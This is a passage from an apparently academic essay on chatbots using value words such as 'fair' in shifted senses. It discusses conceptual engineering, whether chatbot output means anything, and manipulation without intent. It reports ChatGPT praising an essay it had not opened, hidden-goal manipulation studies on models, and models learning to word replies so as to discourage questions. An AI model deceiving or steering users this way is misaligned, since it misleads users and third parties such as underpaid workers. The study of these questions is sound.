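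She takes her main example from the journalist Masha Gessen's account of Soviet elections. Voters had to attend, and each received a ballot with one name already filled in for each office and dropped it into a box in full view. Officials called this the "free expression of citizen will". The ritual had none of the features that a free election needs, but the phrase still sounded like praise, and anyone who objected could expect to hear "How can you be against free elections?" Gessen adds that this left citizens without words for what they had been through.

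Openness doesn't make such a phrase acceptable. Marques also lists "managed democracy", an expression from Russian politics. The adjective makes clear that this is not the usual kind of democracy, but the noun still conveys the usual approval. Good motives don't make such a phrase acceptable either. Marques quotes a Soviet citizen who doubted the Five Year Plan but put his doubts aside because he believed he was helping to build a new society.

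Marques offers the constitutive definition because the causal one is hard to apply in advance, when nobody can foresee all the effects of a change. With the constitutive definition, we can judge blatant cases immediately. Suppose the chatbot wrote, "By 'fair' I mean whatever you would personally prefer", and awarded the whole $9,000 to the manager's best friend. It would have marked its sense explicitly but still perverted the word, because fairness is partly meant to restrain the preferences of whoever is dividing the money.

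Replacement cost isn't a blatant case, because some people do think that what a worker could earn in the market bears on what he should be paid. The manager and the chatbot would be arguing about whether that sense fits the values behind "fair". Similarly, Gallie's rival camps could each accuse the other of perverting "democracy". The causal definition doesn't settle the matter either. Replacement cost gives the first worker $1,000 that a split by hours would give the second, and one needs a view about fairness to say whether that leaves people worse off. Marques says that permissible revisions have no harmful consequences, but hardly any change to people's pay could meet that condition.

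### The merits of a sense and the way it spreads

Marques objects mainly to certain senses, while Klenk, Shields, and Queloz and Bieber object to ways of spreading a sense. The first objection belongs to conceptual ethics, which is about which concepts people should use. The second belongs to the ethics of implementation, which is about what someone may do to get others to use them. Sebastian Köhler and Herman Veluwenkamp discuss how the two subjects are related in *Conceptual ethics and the ethics of implementation* (2025), whose subtitle refers to a possible "case for divorce". In a 2024 article in *Mind*, they argued that people who revise concepts should focus on what they call normative functions, roughly the worthwhile things that a concept allows people to do.

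Marking bears on how a sense spreads, but not on whether the sense is a good one. The company's financial motive doesn't show that replacement cost is irrelevant to fairness, since a greedy person may be right. And a clear explanation with an invitation to refuse doesn't show that replacement cost is a good basis for dividing a bonus.

The question of whether it is permissible to spread a concept may not be fully separate from the question of whether the concept is good. Smyth's test makes permissibility depend partly on whether people have reason to want the concept, which is close to asking whether it is a good one. Marques's causal definition likewise takes into account the harm a revision does once people adopt it. Even so, a manager who is told only that the chatbot was open about the sense it gave a word still has to ask whether that sense is a good one.

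### Gaining by moving the word

A chatbot company may have an interest that the lobbyist for a single bill lacks. Suppose it measures its success by how many users call its advice fair, and it surveys the same 100 managers each month. Its chatbot always recommends splitting bonuses by replacement cost and says so. In January, 50 of the managers call the advice fair. By June, 30 more have started using "fair" as the chatbot does, so 80 call the same splits fair. The company's score has risen by 30 points without any change in the bonuses workers are offered.

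The company could also have reached 80 by giving better advice, for example by recommending a split by hours to 30 of the managers who wanted one. Its score would be the same either way, so telling the two cases apart requires also judging the advice by what the managers meant by "fair" in January.

| | Managers who call the advice fair | Advice that is fair in the managers' January sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
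| January | 50 | 50 |
| June, after better advice | 80 | 80 |
| June, after a change in the word | 80 | 50 |

Most businesses, such as restaurants, have little influence over what their customers mean by words like "delicious", so they have to improve the product to get better reviews. The chatbot, however, discusses fairness with the same people who will later rate its fairness, so it can influence what they mean by "fair". Marking doesn't remove the incentive to do so, since every reply in the example was marked.

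A rise from 50 to 80 doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The 30 managers may have heard a good argument and changed their minds, in which case they are better judges of pay than they were in January. But the score would be the same if they had merely got used to the chatbot's way of talking, so the company can't cite it as evidence that its sense of "fair" is an improvement. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out that choosing a metric for a concept such as fairness is a form of conceptual engineering. By counting users' verdicts, the company has adopted the view that fairness is whatever users currently call fair.

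The company could judge the advice by a standard that the chatbot can't influence. It could ask people who have never used the chatbot, ask the workers, or keep comparing the splits with those the managers wanted in January. But *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change what "fairness" means in practice simply by taking part in markets, so a fixed standard may be out of date after a few years. Somebody must decide when to update it, and the company is a poor choice because it knows which update would raise its score.

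Shields's fourth sign suggests a smaller step. The chatbot could tell the manager how the company measures the chatbot's success, and she could then treat its case for replacement cost with some caution. But disclosure wouldn't remove the incentive, and a manager who has never thought about the score may not know what to do with the information.

### Complaints that depend on marking

A defender of marking can accept all of this and reply that marking is still necessary, because without it nobody could make these complaints. The history of the torture memo supports this. Its definition applied for nearly two years before the memo leaked in June 2004 and caused an outcry, and Luban could point to the missing precedent only because he could read the reasoning. Critics of the pyramid scheme bill could quote its clause about participants, which they could not have done if the sponsors had merely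 said that they opposed pyramid schemes.

The reply is also consistent with Queloz and Bieber's claim that their three conditions reinforce one another. It is hard to hold a company accountable for a sense of "fair" that it has never stated.

"Necessary" is a little too strong, since a determined outsider could sometimes work out an unstated sense. Someone who knew the hours and the replacement costs for many bonuses could check which of the two the chatbot's answers followed. But few people have that information.

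Marking also doesn't reach everyone with a complaint. The Soviet voters already knew what their "free" elections consisted of, and needed the freedom to say so. The second worker is free to speak, but the chatbot gave its explanation only to his manager. Unless she passes it on with the $2,000, he knows no more about how the chatbot arrived at his share than if it had explained nothing.

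## Whether a chatbot can manipulate without intending to

Most of the complaints so far concern the aims of someone, such as a lobbyist or a company that wants fewer questions. The chatbot that gives the manager her three sums may have no aims. Some philosophers go further and deny that it says anything. If they are right, the chatbot can't have used "fair" in a new sense, because it hasn't meant anything by the word.

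### Whether the reply means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. They imagine Sita, who sees something in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be talking about that, yet most people would judge that she said something false. So her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. Words like "tall" also depend on intentions. If Sita calls a five-year-old of 130 centimetres tall, what she says is true only because she means tall for his age.

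They don't require the intention to be conscious, only that a thought with a certain content explains what the speaker says. They think a language model fails even this test because it learns only which fragments of text tend to follow which. They add that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about animals or baseball.

That last point is true only of the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a model then adjusts its representation of each word to the surrounding text, so "racket" near "tennis" gets a different representation from "racket" near "din". But their case doesn't depend on this, because they deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, which they too think chatbots probably lack.

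Their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead, has said something false and loses the point. She didn't intend to use the word "rats", but it keeps its ordinary meaning. On their theory, a speaker produces a particular word when her speech process selects it from her mental vocabulary, and that word traces back through earlier speakers to whoever coined it. A chatbot acquires words from people's writing and selects them by a comparable process, so its sentences have their ordinary meanings. Similarly, a chess program makes chess moves without intentionally following the rules. Whether the chatbot means anything by its sentences is a separate question.

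Stojnić also holds that when a word seems to change its meaning, someone has coined a new word with the same spelling, as when someone names a pet aardvark Napoleon. On this view, whether the chatbot's reply about the bonus is true depends on which "fair" it selected. If it was the ordinary word, the reply is false. If pay consultants coined their own "fair" and the chatbot learned it as a separate word, the reply may be true, and the manager has mistaken one word for another.

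Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but denies that users are deluded. He thinks users are playing a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop, just as a banana can be a dagger on stage whatever the farmer intended. Within the game, a character speaks and its words have meanings. Users can also learn things from the game that are true outside it. Someone who reports "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" says something literally false but still passes on a useful fact, and people learn from calculators in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly argue that chatbots seem to make sense because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it "ersatz meaning".

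### Whether the chatbot can propose anything

On all these theories, the manager still reads "fair" in one of her usual senses and forms a false belief. The theories differ on whether the chatbot can make a proposal about the word.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the chatbot proposes nothing, even when it openly gives reasons and invites the manager to refuse. The explanation would still help her, since she would read it as if a competent speaker had written it and learn where the figures came from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because it preserves what the author wrote. By the same reasoning, if a company wrote the proposal and the chatbot merely repeated it, the words would be meaningful and the proposal would be the company's.

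On Stone and Stojnić's view, the sentence "I suggest counting replacement cost" means what it appears to mean. But a chatbot may lack the belief and intention that Hansen requires of a proposer, in which case "I suggest" misdescribes the chatbot. Stone and Stojnić discuss a more serious case, in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it would judge her essays by reading them "the same way an editor or agent would", and then praised one it had not opened. A chatbot that says it finds an argument about fairness convincing may be misleading its user in the same way.

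On Mallory's account, a fictional character makes the proposal, and the manager can adopt it in earnest, much as readers adopt words from novels. But she can't hold a fictional character responsible for its reasons, so if she wants someone to defend the proposal she must ask the company. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue instead that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent, which can make suggestions and assertions like anyone else, though Cappelen doubts that people negotiate over words as often as philosophers say. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist of.

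A further problem is that the speakers Plunkett and Sundell describe convey views about a word without stating them. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, a speaker conveys something unstated only if the hearer can suppose that she believes it. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly sees no good reason to attribute beliefs to chatbots, but observes that they seem to handle at least some unstated meanings, which is a problem for Grice's account.

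Barker's mechanism requires less of the speaker, since his visitor could have learned the local standard for "tall" from a sign saying that Feynman is tall. So a chatbot can change someone's standard for a word without having any view about the word. Stone and Stojnić go further, claiming that conventional rules, rather than intentions, govern how conversations settle vague standards and controversial meanings. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown this for chatbots.

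### Intentions and incentives

Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it. Klenk thinks manipulation can be open but still requires an aim. Many AI researchers define it similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. On any of these definitions, a chatbot without goals can't manipulate the manager, although the people who built or instructed it can.

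*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses influence that a system learns even though its designers never intended it. The paper distinguishes incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour improves its score in training. It has intent if we can understand it as planning how the behaviour will serve some objective. Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change them, and harm concerns whether the influence leaves them worse off.

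They then give a more exact test, under which a system has an incentive to influence people if its actions can raise its score by changing a person. A recommender system, for example, may get more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. Having an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with every way of treating intent in a definition of manipulation. If the definition requires intent, investigators need a way to measure it, and no method has general support. If it leaves intent out, it counts accidents as manipulation, such as the effects of random actions a system tries during training. They stress that when they speak of a system's intent, they are not making a claim about its mind or excusing its designers. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who knows about an influence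 is persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This fits badly with Klenk's example of the daughter who gives up her trip to New York, since her father influences her openly but leaves her free to go.

Later papers apply the scheme to law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but doubts that covertness is essential, because guilt trips can be manipulative even when they are obvious. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) asks what could count as intention if the system has none. It suggests the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the effects someone could have foreseen. The last resembles negligence and is close to the standard LaCroix and colleagues apply to people who talk misleadingly about AI.

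Others would drop the intention requirement. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that an algorithm can itself manipulate people without intending to, roughly when its influence takes the form it does because of how people are likely to react. *Rethinking Manipulation* similarly argues that an influence nobody intends may still be no accident if its function is to have that effect.

Whether a chatbot can manipulate without intending to is partly a question about how people should use the word "manipulation". There are good reasons to extend the word to machines, since the harm may be the same and regulators need a name for it. But a company accused of manipulation will normally think its motives are being criticized. Anyone who uses the word for a system that nobody directed to manipulate people should say that nobody did, for the same reasons that a chatbot should explain when it uses "fair"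 in an unusual sense.

### Three origins of the same reply

The chatbot's unexplained answer of $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000 could come about in at least three ways.

It could be a quirk the model picked up from pay consultants' documents in training. Training rewarded the model for predicting those documents, and its score didn't depend on any effect on a reader. So by Carroll and colleagues' test it had no incentive to influence the manager, and nobody intended to mislead her.

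Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and the quirk could come from that training. Carroll and colleagues warn that it can reward whatever wins approval, including an air of authority that hides mistakes. Suppose raters preferred replies that called a split fair without explanation, because these sounded more confident. The model then had an incentive to influence raters, since their reactions raised its score, and that incentive shaped the reply the manager receives. On the intention-free view, this may be enough for the chatbot to have manipulated her.

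In another version, the manager's employer runs the chatbot for its staff and secretly instructs it to divide bonuses by replacement cost, call the result fair and not mention the basis. On Susser and colleagues' account, the employer has manipulated the manager, and the chatbot was its instrument. The chatbot plays a larger part if the employer specifies only a goal, such as getting managers to ask fewer questions. If the chatbot then works out for itself that calling the division fair without explanation will achieve this, it has planned how to influence the manager, which is what Carroll and colleagues mean by intent.

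Finally, the model itself might have acquired the aim. Suppose training rewarded conversations that ended without further questions, and the model learned to choose words that discourage questions, though no person wrote this down as a goal. Carroll and colleagues would find an incentive to discourage questions, and would also find intent if the model reliably planned its wording to do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the model had this intent, since they think a language model could intend at most to predict text. Stone and Stojnić would also hesitate to attribute intent, because forming an intention normally involves committing to an outcome, and they doubt that choosing whatever scores highest involves such a commitment.

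| Origin | Did anyone intend to influence the manager? | Did training reward influencing people? | Was the effect foreseeable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of consultants | No | No | Only if the developer knew about the usage |
| Employer's hidden instruction | Yes, the employer | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Aim learned in training | Only if the model's planning counts as intention | Yes | Probably, if the developer knew what it was rewarding |

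Carroll and colleagues also report a definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. A chatbot can observe whether the manager asks another question, but not what she later pays the second worker. So under this definition it could intend her to stop asking questions without intending him to lose $1,000.

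Intention-based accounts are better for deciding whom to blame, but incentive-based accounts are more useful for stopping the replies because they identify what to change. The developer could correct the data in the first case and the reward in the last. Where there is a hidden instruction, someone would only have to delete it.

### What developers ask of their chatbots

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells it not to pursue hidden agendas and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It treats an influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also explains that Anthropic generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean. This describes the document's own language, but a chatbot that used words the same way wouldn't call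 the replacement-cost split fair without comment.

OpenAI's specification tells its assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts or selectively emphasising viewpoints.

These rules apply most directly to an aim the model has acquired for itself. They also cover some hidden instructions, since the constitution lets a business restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against their interests. An employer could reply that a split by replacement cost isn't against the manager's interests and that the second worker isn't the user. The rules help least with a quirk of training, because a chatbot without an agenda can obey a ban on agendas and still mislead the manager. A rule about explaining words used in unusual senses would help her more.

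### Tests with a hidden goal

Two groups have tested how models behave when they have something to hide from the user. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing between two purchases. In each, the model received a secret objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked with a simulated user for four turns, writing private reasoning before every reply. A language model acting as judge compared the reasoning with the reply and scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10.

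One of these tactics, "obfuscation", includes "redefining specialized terms" to make a risk or violation seem less serious. It averaged between 2 and 3 points and appeared mostly in the early turns. Yue and colleagues interpret the pattern as an attempt to control definitions before moving on to false information and emotional pressure. Obfuscation had almost no correlation with how well the simulated users resisted (-0.08), whereas emotional blackmail had a strong negative correlation (-0.81).

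These results provide little evidence about how often models choose loaded words to move people. The judge was instructed not to give a score of 0 lightly, and to count even one sentence of unnecessary sympathy. The same category includes avoiding a clear answer for two turns, which may just be caution. When Yue and colleagues told the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its obfuscation score rose. The simulated users were also instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targeted their weaknesses. Their resistance score fell only if their thinking visibly changed, so it could easily miss someone like the manager, who never notices anything to resist.

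In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India for nine experiments about public policy, finance and health. Some participants read information cards and others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in one version, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The model could change what participants believed and did, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded.

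Neither test isolates the effect of a value word. Both also give the model its goal, so they are much more relevant to the employer's hidden instruction than to an aim that a model acquires in training.

### Evidence of concealment

Unflagged and concealed uses can look identical on the manager's screen, so evidence of concealment has to come from elsewhere. If the employer wrote an instruction not to mention replacement cost, that instruction is evidence. If nobody wrote one, the model's private reasoning may help, for instance if it includes a remark that an explanation would invite questions. Such a remark would be stronger evidence if it were unprompted, unlike the plans in *CogManip*, which instructed every model to write down how it planned to achieve its secret objective.

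Changing the circumstances may be a better way to find out whether a chatbot intends an outcome. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one action over another. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been certain whatever it chose. The definition concerns behaviour, so it applies to a chatbot whether or not it has a mind.

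Suppose a tester suspects that a chatbot leaves out replacement cost to prevent questions. She tells it that nobody can reply to a memo, then has it answer the bonus question in 100 live chats and 100 memos. If it mentions replacement cost in 70 memos but only 10 chats, the chatbot seems to be leaving it out of the chats to avoid questions.

A more innocent explanation is that a good writer explains more when the reader can't ask questions. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment with splits by hours, which managers seldom question. If the chatbot explains these in 45 memos and 40 chats, the format accounts for little of the earlier difference. If a quirk of training were the cause, the chatbot would leave out replacement cost about equally often in memos and chats.

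A company that runs this test may learn that its chatbot has only picked up a bad habit. If the company then keeps the wording because managers don't notice, the use becomes concealed, even though the reply hasn't changed.

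## Whether hearers notice and take up an unflagged sense

If people usually notice when someone uses a value term in an unexpected sense, and either object or knowingly let it pass, then unflagged use would be close to the ordinary give and take that Lewis and Ludlow describe. The critics have a stronger case if people usually miss the change, and a stronger one still if people later adopt the new sense themselves. The manager falls in between, because she misses the change but still means by "fair" what she always meant.

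Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments close to this subject, but most of them track words rather than senses. Counting a manager's words would show that she had picked up the term "replacement-weighted" from her chatbot, but not that she had picked up a new sense of "fair" and now calls a bonus fair only when it follows replacement cost.

### Settling on a name

In Brennan and Clark's 1996 card-matching experiments, partners settled on shared terms for objects, such as "pennyloafer". They probably would not have agreed without talking, since two separate pairs had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. Partners tended to keep a shared term even when a simpler one would have done. Brennan and Clark concluded that a speaker who names an object is proposing a way to think of it, which the partner may accept or refuse. In one pair,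 the partners used "red dog" and "red lab" and did not accept each other's term until the last round.

*When conceptual pacts are broken* compares two explanations of why conversation partners converge on a term. They may simply come to associate the term with an object because they have heard it used that way, or they may have formed a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement to see the object in a particular way. The difference matters for unflagged use because a hearer who joins a pact has accepted a way of seeing the object, if only tacitly, whereas an association can form without any agreement.

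The delay Hansen reports when a partner switches terms comes from an unexpected word. The manager reads "fair", the word she expected, so she has no such reason to pause.

### One word changed in a news article

Unlike the jurors at the Boston physician's trial, who heard both "baby" and "fetus", a newspaper reader may see only one of the words. Simon and Jerit (2007), in *Toward a Theory Relating Political Discourse, Media, and Public Opinion*, tested what difference it makes to see only one.

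Simon and Jerit studied the American debate about banning what opponents called "partial-birth abortion". In *Stenberg v. Carhart*, a Supreme Court case about Nebraska's ban, the written arguments for the ban used "baby" or "child" about six times as often as the arguments against it. From 1996 to 2000, the *New York Times* tended to use "baby" more after members of Congress had done so. Public support for a ban seemed to rise and fall with the press's use of the word, though Simon and Jerit had only 12 polls.

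The experiment used a *New York Times* article that contained "fetus" 16 times. Some participants read it unchanged, some read it with "baby" replacing "fetus" throughout, and some read a version that alternated between the two. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their view of a ban from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for).

| What participants read | Participants | Average support for a ban |
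| --- | --- | --- |
| Article with "fetus" | 50 | 3.96 |
| Article with "baby" | 51 | 4.84 |
| Article with both words | 49 | 4.84 |
| No article | 35 | 4.91 |

Changing one noun lowered support by almost a full point, although every fact in the article stayed the same. Readers also took up the word they had read, "fetus" or "baby", and mostly used it when they summarised the article.

This is good evidence for Stevenson's claim that a word's emotional charge can shift attitudes without new information. It doesn't show what happens when a word changes its sense, because "baby" and "fetus" both kept their usual meanings. Simon and Jerit also didn't measure whether readers noticed the wording, only their attitudes.

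The result for the mixed article is the most interesting one for the dispute about unflagged use. Simon and Jerit had expected people to settle on one of the two vocabularies instead of averaging them, and they interpret the result as a kind of public reasoning. They concede that the word "baby" may simply have triggered an automatic protective response. A simpler interpretation is that readers already thought in terms of "baby", as the control group suggests, and seeing both words didn't change that. Whichever interpretation is right, "fetus" influenced readers only when "baby" didn't also appear. That supports those who tolerate loaded words when an opponent is there to answer, and it is a reason to worry about the manager, who hears only from the chatbot.

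Simon and Jerit also report that Republicans, Democrats and Independents responded to "fetus" in much the same way, so people did not filter the word through their politics. The data don't justify much confidence in this. The estimated difference between neighbouring political groups was close to zero, but its standard error was 0.41, so the data are also compatible with a difference of about 0.8 points in either direction. That is nearly as large as the whole effect of the word, which was 0.84.

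### Learning a sense from use alone

People can learn what a word means just by hearing others apply it. Markham, Rabagliati and Bramley (2024), in *Slow mapping words as incremental meaning refinement*, studied how adults revise their guesses as they do this. They asked 100 people to imagine visiting a planet where aliens introduce their relatives using unfamiliar words. Each time an alien used a word such as "zerg", the screen highlighted one person on a family tree, and participants marked everyone else they thought the word could apply to.

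Markham and colleagues showed some participants an alien using "zerg" three times for aunts and then once for a grandmother. Others saw the grandmother first. The most natural meaning for the whole set is "female relative", but the researchers predicted that people who had already settled on "aunt" would change their guess to "aunt or grandmother" instead of starting again. The order affected the final answers for two of the three invented words. For the third, answers varied too widely to show a clear effect.

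Participants usually changed their guess when an alien applied the word to someone the guess excluded, and they tended to broaden the old meaning. When the aliens' examples came in the order designed to mislead, 66% of final answers included everyone covered by the previous answer. But participants rarely changed a guess that still fitted the examples. Someone who had guessed "cousin" would keep that guess even when every example was a cousin on the mother's side.

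If people treat familiar words in the same way, they should notice more easily when a speaker broadens a word than when a speaker narrows it. If a speaker calls something "harm" that a hearer would never call harm, this conflicts with her sense of the word. If the speaker uses "harm" only for physical injuries, she sees no conflict, because she already counts injuries as harm. She may never realise that the speaker excludes damage to a reputation unless the speaker denies that some ruined reputation was a harm.

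The experiment also suggests that a hearer who does take up a revised sense may end up with a sense nobody intended. A manager who has always judged fairness by hours, and who sees a few splits based on replacement cost, might conclude that "fair" means "by hours, except for people who are hard to replace".

However, the experimenters told participants that the aliens always used their words correctly, so participants could not respond to a strange use of a familiar word in the obvious way, by deciding that the speaker had made a mistake. They were like the people in Ludlow's example who defer to a botanist about elms. Someone with firm views about fairness would probably be harder to influence.

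### Picking up a chatbot's words

The best evidence that people adopt a chatbot's vocabulary comes from *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez et al., 2024), which the researchers have since extended with an experiment. In the experiment, 496 native English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms for things in the pictures, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time.

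The effect continued after the game. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described nine new pictures for an imagined human partner, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, and most of those attributed it to region or style.

So people can copy a chatbot's choice of words without realising it. But someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" still uses the word for the same things, so she has nothing to object to. That she failed to notice a harmless synonym is weak evidence that she would fail to notice a sense that cost one of her workers $1,000. The study also covered only one session, so it can't show how long the habit lasts.

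Yakura and colleagues looked for a wider effect in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often. To estimate how often speakers would have said the word without ChatGPT, the researchers combined usage records for words that ChatGPT didn't overuse but that had followed a similar path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release, then fell to 15% below it. The use of words such as "boast" and "meticulous" stayed elevated.

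The decline of "delve" began around the time OpenAI released a new model and people started to talk about the word as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoided it once it might make them sound inauthentic. If so, people can resist a chatbot's influence when they know what to look for. A sense is much harder to spot than a word, since counting how often podcasters say "fair" doesn't show what they mean by it.

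Changes in writing are even larger, but they are weaker evidence of uptake because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, a model may put a word in a text without the word ever entering the writer's vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added to the medical database PubMed in 2024. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, report that styles have become more alike on Reddit and in scientific writing. They warn that people's perspectives may converge too, but people who write in similar styles could still have quite different ideas of what is fair.

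In actual conversations, the chatbot seems to adapt to the user more than the user adapts to it. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages and measured how much more likely each side was to use a common noun when the other had just used it. In English, the increase was about 14 percentage points for users and 44 for ChatGPT, compared with 10 to 13 for people talking to each other. The conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Some of the shared nouns would also occur without any adaptation, because both sides are discussing the same subject.

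*Mind the Style* (2026) also found little general convergence between users' language and that of a chatbot called NAVI. The two did resemble each other in some categories, most strongly in vocabulary about work and only weakly in words for feelings. The researchers advise caution because the task was narrow and they ran many comparisons.

This asymmetry protects the manager less than it appears to. If she writes "fair", the chatbot will write "fair" too, and the shared word may make it harder to see that they apply it differently.

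### How models and people understand contested words

The replacement-cost reply is an invented example, and a user can take up a shifted sense from a chatbot only if the chatbot uses the word differently than she does. Researchers have compared models with people on many value-laden words, but mostly by studying word associations.

Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 times for the first three words it associated with each of 25 sensitive concepts, including ones to do with violence, discrimination and mental health. He compared its answers with people's answers to the same task, using software that gives similar sentences similar positions in a mathematical space. For 22 of the concepts, the model's answers were closer on average to any one person's than people's answers were to each other. They were further away only for "suicide".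 The spread of people's answers was also about 3.4 times that of the model's.

These findings are compatible. Suppose three people are at 0, 5 and 10 on a scale. They are on average 6.7 apart, but a model that always answers 5 is on average only 3.3 from them. A user may therefore find a chatbot's idea of a concept more familiar than another person's, even though the chatbot gives everyone the same intermediate idea. This concern differs from the worry that a chatbot will use a sense nobody expects. It is closer to what Gallie would fear, because people would have fewer rivals to argue against.

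Durstewitz also cites research by Marti and colleagues that found that people are largely unaware of how much the concepts behind their words differ. This counts against Rudolph's assumption that hearers usually realise, at least implicitly, when a word is up for discussion. It only partly supports the critics, because it suggests that people also misunderstand each other when no chatbot is involved.

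Models look less human on a different test. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For each noun, they compared how often models' and people's answers fell into categories such as emotion and social life. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, no model scored above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would score about 0.97. The models gave more associated words than people did and mentioned feelings less often. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

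But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate 751 nouns on qualities such as morality and emotion, the best model scored 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. So a model can recognise how a word relates to feelings or morality when asked, even if it doesn't mention this unprompted. A chatbot that gives an odd account of fairness without being asked might give quite an ordinary one to a manager who questions it.

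Neither test shows how a model applies a word. One person may associate "justice" with courtrooms and another with anger, yet both may call the same verdict just. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) comes closer because it compared people's and models' ratings of how moral particular acts were. Small wording changes could completely change a scenario's meaning. People rated campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to free wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally.

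The models may have missed the significance of one word in the scenario, which is how the paper explains the result, so it would be hasty to conclude that they used a different sense of "moral". They included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may not make this mistake. A user couldn't tell whether a model had missed the word or used a different sense, since either way she reads that a campaign is moral and can't see the reason for that answer.

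The most relevant comparison for "fair" is *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, in which GPT-4o almost never chose the equal division that people chose most often. But GPT-4o was choosing between ordinary conceptions of fairness, which don't include a split by replacement cost.

### Changing a concept without redefining it

A chatbot might change how people think with a word without changing its definition. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, point out that a concept also has prototypes, the examples people regard as typical. Two people may define "nurse" the same way, yet one may always picture a woman.

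Language models learn such prototypes from human writing. Given a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, ChatGPT tended to take "she" to mean the nurse, even where this made no sense. Models can also exaggerate a pattern. In one set of images, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on the images raised the figure to 68%. Developers who correct such biases must decide which examples ought to seem typical, so Rudolph and colleagues regard this correction as conceptual engineering. They hope corrected models will help change how people use the words.

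If a chatbot defines "harm" as people usually do but illustrates it only with physical injuries, its users might become slower to think of a ruined reputation as harm. A rule requiring chatbots to explain unusual senses wouldn't catch this change, because the chatbot never used the word in an unusual sense. Varying the examples might work better.

In a conference talk, Wang (2026) goes further, arguing that AI models are already conceptual engineers. She says that when some models make predictions about people, they construct their own social concepts, which differ from human ones because of compromises that developers can't avoid. These concepts can then replace the human ones and change how people understand themselves.

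A model could sort people in a new way. If a lender's software divides applicants into "reliable" and "unreliable" by some pattern in their spending, staff who use its labels have a new way to apply an old word of praise. Wang's talk presents an argument but no experiment to test whether staff would come to think of reliability in that way. They may instead treat the label as a company code and go on judging their friends' reliability by whether those friends keep promises.

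### What a test of "fair" would need

None of these experiments used a familiar value word in an unexpected sense without explaining it, and then checked both whether people noticed and how they used the word afterwards.

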